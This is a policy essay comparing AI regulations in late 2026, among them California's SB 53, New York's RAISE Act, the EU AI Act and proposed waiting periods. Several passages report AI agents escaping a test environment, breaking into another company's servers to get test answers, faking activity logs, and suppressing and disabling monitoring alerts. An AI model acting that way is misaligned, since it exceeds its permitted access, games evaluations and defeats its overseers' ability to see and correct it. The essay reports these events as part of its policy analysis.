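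People who ask for more evidence of a danger are sometimes right, although those who did so about tobacco and fossil fuels now look dishonest or foolish because the danger proved real. In 1977 American regulators proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it had caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress postponed the ban, required a warning label and called for more research. Scientists later found that the tumours arose in a way that does not apply to humans, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. Demands for evidence may have delayed both good and bad rules, and nobody has counted how often each happened.

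Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, makes the case for caution. He has argued that an early law locks in today's guesses about a technology that will soon change, and that legislators seldom go back and correct the law. A new regulator also has reasons to expand its work, and large companies can influence it more easily than small ones can. Ball generally prefers regulating what people do with AI to regulating the models themselves, and he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models.

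That bill illustrates his point about guesses. It identified dangerous models mainly by how much computation developers used to train them. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed it, OpenAI released a model that owed much of its ability to extra computation used while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. Legislators could have updated the threshold, but only after noticing the problem and finding time to act, which took Parliament 31 years with the Locomotive Act.

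Ball's objections apply most strongly to detailed duties and new agencies, and much less to disclosure. In October 2024 he and Kokotajlo wrote an article for Time magazine calling on leading AI companies to disclose dangerous new abilities, publish the goals they train their models to follow, explain why they consider those models safe, and protect whistleblowers. Kokotajlo now proposes a treaty to delay superintelligence and Ball is wary of most early regulation, yet they could agree on what the public should know. This information is useful to both because either could learn from it that he is wrong.

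### What divides the two sides

Hardly any of these disputes depends on whether Edison or Watt was replaceable. People who agree about the history of technology still disagree about AI policy when they differ on how fast AI will advance, whether later action could undo the harm, and how much they trust regulators.

Buterin's view of Plan A depends on how fast AI will advance. He would side with the plan's critics if he were sure that AI was a normal technology, but he would be closer to its supporters, even though he finds the plan naive, if he were sure that superintelligence would arrive by 2030. He is sure of neither. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can put a meaningful probability on such outcomes, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable model. That is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but a government that rejects a restriction is still acting as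 if the danger were unlikely enough to accept.

An invented example shows how the three disagreements interact. Suppose a government is considering a strict limit on AI development. If AI advances fast and regulators run the limit well, the government gains 40 compared with waiting. If AI advances slowly, it loses 10 even if the limit is well run. With a badly run limit, it loses 20 either way. The table shows how likely fast progress must be for the limit to be worth having. In the last column, a government that waited could still undo half the harm later, so a well-run limit gains only 20 if AI advances fast.

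| Chance that regulators run the limit well | Harm is irreversible | Half of the harm can be undone later |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 24 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 37 per cent | 62 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 60 per cent | 100 per cent |

Two people who both put the chance of fast progress at 40 per cent can therefore disagree about the limit. Someone who trusts regulators and fears irreversible harm should support it, while someone who gives regulators an even chance of running it well should oppose it, even if the harm would be permanent.

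Trust also depends on whom people fear most. Krier has observed that reactions to such proposals depend less on how capable people expect AI to become than on whether they worry more about AI taking over, companies taking over or governments abusing their power. Mowshowitz disagrees and thinks expectations about superintelligence should matter most. In the table, either trust in regulation or expectations about progress can decide whether the limit is worth having. If harm is irreversible and the chance of good regulation is 90 per cent, the limit is worth having for anyone who thinks fast progress at least 24 per cent likely. If that chance is 30 per cent, the limit is not worth having even if fast progress is certain.

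## Imperfect AI policies in practice

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union passed AI laws with known gaps while experts still disagreed about how fast AI will advance, and at least one of those gaps has already mattered.

### The reasoning behind disclosure rules

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of researchers how the state should regulate advanced AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) offered principles and took no position on any bill. It argued that because the technology is so new, officials should consider evidence beyond harm that has already happened, including modelling, tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave, and the history of other industries.

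Bommasani and colleagues also thought that early choices could shape the technology for a long time, as early choices about the internet had. But officials knew little, because AI companies disclosed little about their training data, their safety tests or their products' effects. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommended rules to produce more information, under which companies would publish more about their systems, outside evaluators would check the companies' claims, employees could safely report dangers, and the state would collect reports of accidents. They expected any threshold for deciding which companies to regulate to go out of date, and advised governments to prepare to change both the number and what it measures.

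### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report on their risk assessments when they release a model, give the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation for reporting serious dangers.

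An analysis for the California State Assembly called this approach "very light-touch". The law left out the outside audits and the shutdown switch that SB 1047 would have required. Legislators acknowledged in the law's opening findings that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and need another law.

Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes.

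The law would be easy to reverse. The legislature can amend or repeal it by an ordinary vote, and the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so complying required little new work from them. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

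### An attack below the reporting threshold

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI disclosed the attack in July. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

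The problem was the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage). The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so a lawyer could argue that the fourth category applied, but the state did not interpret it that way.

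Bommasani and colleagues had advised California to look beyond observed harm, yet SB 53's reporting rule mostly applies only after harm has happened. The law's yearly review doesn't solve this, because it covers the three definitions that determine who must report but not the one that determines what they must report.

Newsom responded on 18 September with an executive order asking experts how to bring loss-of-control incidents into the law (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). The experts published their recommendations two months later. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists wider incident reporting within 48 hours, mandatory independent tests, a state power to shut down dangerous systems, and limits on using AI to design AI. None of these recommendations is law yet, but legislators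 can propose bills when they return on 7 December.

The detailed proposal came four months after the public failure, which is fast compared with the 31 years Parliament took to revise the Locomotive Act. Weak opposition has probably helped. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It may be less willing to support a power to switch off its models.

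Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have sped up state policy by about two years. Nobody can check either claim, and the bill's audits would have begun only months before the summer of 2026. But auditors with a legal right to enter might have asked questions that the actual investigators could not. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the attack on terms set by OpenAI. Their review covered 18 days in June and July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

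### Enforcement so far

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and has little record of enforcement. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026).

The dispute shows one benefit of disclosure, which lets outsiders compare a company's published promises with its actions. It also exposes a weakness in the law, which punishes a company for breaking its own framework but sets few standards for what the framework must promise. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise writing a vague one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

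On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, which the state could bring against any kind of business. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. The case may clarify what the law requires of AI developers more than SB 53 has, but it could take years.

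### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after legislators promised her changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. This quick correction came from negotiation rather than experience with the law, which does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

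The final version of New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. This saves companies from preparing two sets of documents. But it also copies any mistakes in California's wording, and if one state later improves its definition, the laws will no longer match. Illinois has passed a similar law.

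New York's main addition is an office in its Department of Financial Services. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that large developers will file disclosure statements every two years and share the cost of the office. The office can write regulations, including additional reporting requirements. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face fell outside New York's rules, officials might be able to extend the rules themselves, while California would need a new law. An office with its own staff and income is also harder to abolish than a reporting form. Legislators removed an early requirement for outside audits, so the office will depend heavily on what companies choose to tell it.

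### The EU AI Act and its delays

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, goes much further. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which require the makers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

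Legislators passed the high-risk rules before anyone had written the technical standards for complying with them. The standards were late, and in 2026 the EU postponed most of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

A good argument for this delay was its option value, since committees can finish a technical standard without any company having to obey it. But people who lose a job or a loan because of a faulty system go without the Act's protection for another sixteen months, companies that prepared on time gain nothing from having done so, and the next deadline is less believable. Regulators also won't learn during the delay how well the duties work in practice.

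The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to fine model makers only since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover would face a maximum fine of €600 million, a far stronger deterrent than California's penalties.

Parts of the Act are easy to correct. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can change this figure unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Commission must also consider every year whether to revise the lists of banned and high-risk uses. But changing the duties requires a new law. The first full evaluation is due in August 2029, by which time thousands of companies will have built their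 procedures around the current text.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law for the leading laboratories. It would require risk assessments, outside tests, and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

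The effect of such a wait depends on how fast development is. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each model and then waits 75 days. The wait lengthens the cycle to 255 days and slows progress by about 29 per cent. If AI later cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle 105 days and slows progress by 71 per cent. However quickly it built models, the company could produce fewer than five generations a year. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Still, an advantage of a fixed wait is that it has little effect while progress is slow and a large effect if AI begins to speed up its own development.

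The plan's weak point is the phrase "much stronger". If it meant a gain of at least 50 per cent on some test, a company could improve its score by 20 per cent three times, for a total gain of 73 per cent, without ever having to wait. The length of the wait is also a guess, but a government could easily change 60 days to 30 or 120. It would be harder to remove the power to block training and the profession of evaluators that would grow up around the plan.

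David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which companies influence a rule to serve their own interests, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading company writes the rules for its industry. An evaluation programme that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 4 per cent at one that earns $500 million. Exempting small companies, or dividing the cost according to company size, would meet part of the objection.

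There is little direct evidence on how much capture affects AI rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. It found that businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, and it found little sign that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. That finding doesn't cover Amodei's plan, which was not submitted as a public comment. Sacks's charge also concerns who would benefit, but a rule that helps Anthropic can still reduce a danger to everyone else.

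### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating a bill privately in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

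That is a demanding standard. Even after the Hugging Face attack had happened, California's officials did not think it met the much lower standard for reporting. Evaluators without licences may also be too close to the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. California's experts recommended that the state itself license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.

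The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The Trump administration has pursued the same aim through an executive order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the December 2025 order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws so that companies would not face "50 discordant" state laws.

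A single national rule would be cheaper to follow. But if Congress had replaced SB 53 with a similar federal law early in 2026, California could not now be repairing the gap that the attack revealed, and Congress has been much slower to act. A national law that set a minimum and let states add to it would keep most of the savings and be less likely to lock in a mistake. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin supports the state's plan. He thinks Congress is unlikely to override the state soon and expects a bigger threat from the courts.

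### The Paris Call

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) notes that the Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

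The Paris Call's alerts could be valuable, because several laboratories had similar breakouts in 2026 and might have learned from one another. But a signatory decides for itself when testing is appropriate, and without deadlines nobody can say when it has broken its promise. The Paris Call also gives governments little to tighten later, unlike the Montreal Protocol, which was also too weak at first but had dated limits.

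American companies have made a similar promise at home. At the end of September, the heads of several of the largest signed a voluntary accord with Trump committing them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### OpenAI's pause

In August, OpenAI paused some internal work on a model called Astra, Fortune reported. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the rules that followed. The company now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection and can halt them centrally. Staff must also write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough, and review the model before it moves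 from research to internal use and then to public release.

A company can adopt and correct such rules within days, faster than any legislature. But it can drop them just as quickly, and outsiders see only the evidence it publishes. SB 53 partly remedies this. If OpenAI writes the new rules into its published framework, the law requires it to follow them, although enforcement is weak. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish its reasons within 30 days.

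It is too early to tell whether the rules work. In October OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, which Bonta cites in his lawsuit. This shows why a company's monitoring also needs checking. Some of the behaviour may predate the new rules, so it doesn't show that they have failed.

### What has worked and what remains a promise

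The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Evidence it produces | Ease of correction | Risk of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Published frameworks and confidential reports, but few incidents qualify | Ordinary vote; the yearly review omits the incident definition | Low, though other states have copied its terms |
| RAISE Act (starts January 2027) | Similar reports, plus statements every two years | A state office can add reporting rules | Low to moderate |
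| EU AI Act (partly in force) | Risk assessments and incident reports; little yet from high-risk systems | Easy for some thresholds and lists, slow for duties | High |
| Amodei's plan (proposal) | Potentially a lot, from evaluators inside companies | Easy for the length of the wait, harder for new powers | Moderate |
| Anthropic's bill (draft under revision) | Outside evaluations by unlicensed evaluators | Needs another act of Congress | High if it overrides state laws |
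| Paris Call (voluntary) | Shared alerts, if signatories send them | Signatories can strengthen it only by agreement | Very low |
| OpenAI's rules (in use) | Internal tests and safety cases | Very easy for the company | Very low, but it can also abandon them |

Disclosure can help outsiders hold a company to its word, as the Midas Project tried to do. OpenAI has shown that a leading laboratory can stop its most advanced training and start again, and California has shown that a state can find a fault in its AI law and draft a remedy within months. These results are real but modest. None of the measures has yet been shown to prevent a serious accident, and the independent audits, shutdown powers and waiting periods that might do so are still mostly promises.

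SB 53 has so far largely failed to meet even its more limited aim, which GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes as easing the evidence dilemma by generating evidence. Most of what the public learned about runaway agents in 2026 came from companies that chose to disclose it and from the investigators they let in. The state's first yearly summary of incidents is due from January 2027. Bonta counts 80 known incidents, but if most of them fell below the threshold, as the Hugging Face attack did, the summary could be almost empty.

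A better reporting rule will make incident counts harder to compare across years, because companies will report a larger share of incidents. Suppose there are 100 incidents in one year and companies report 20 per cent of them. The next year a stricter law cuts incidents to 50 and raises the share reported to 60 per cent. The official count rises from 20 to 30, and the law appears to have failed. To measure the true change, the state would need inspectors to count the incidents in a random sample of companies' tests each year, which SB 53 does not require.
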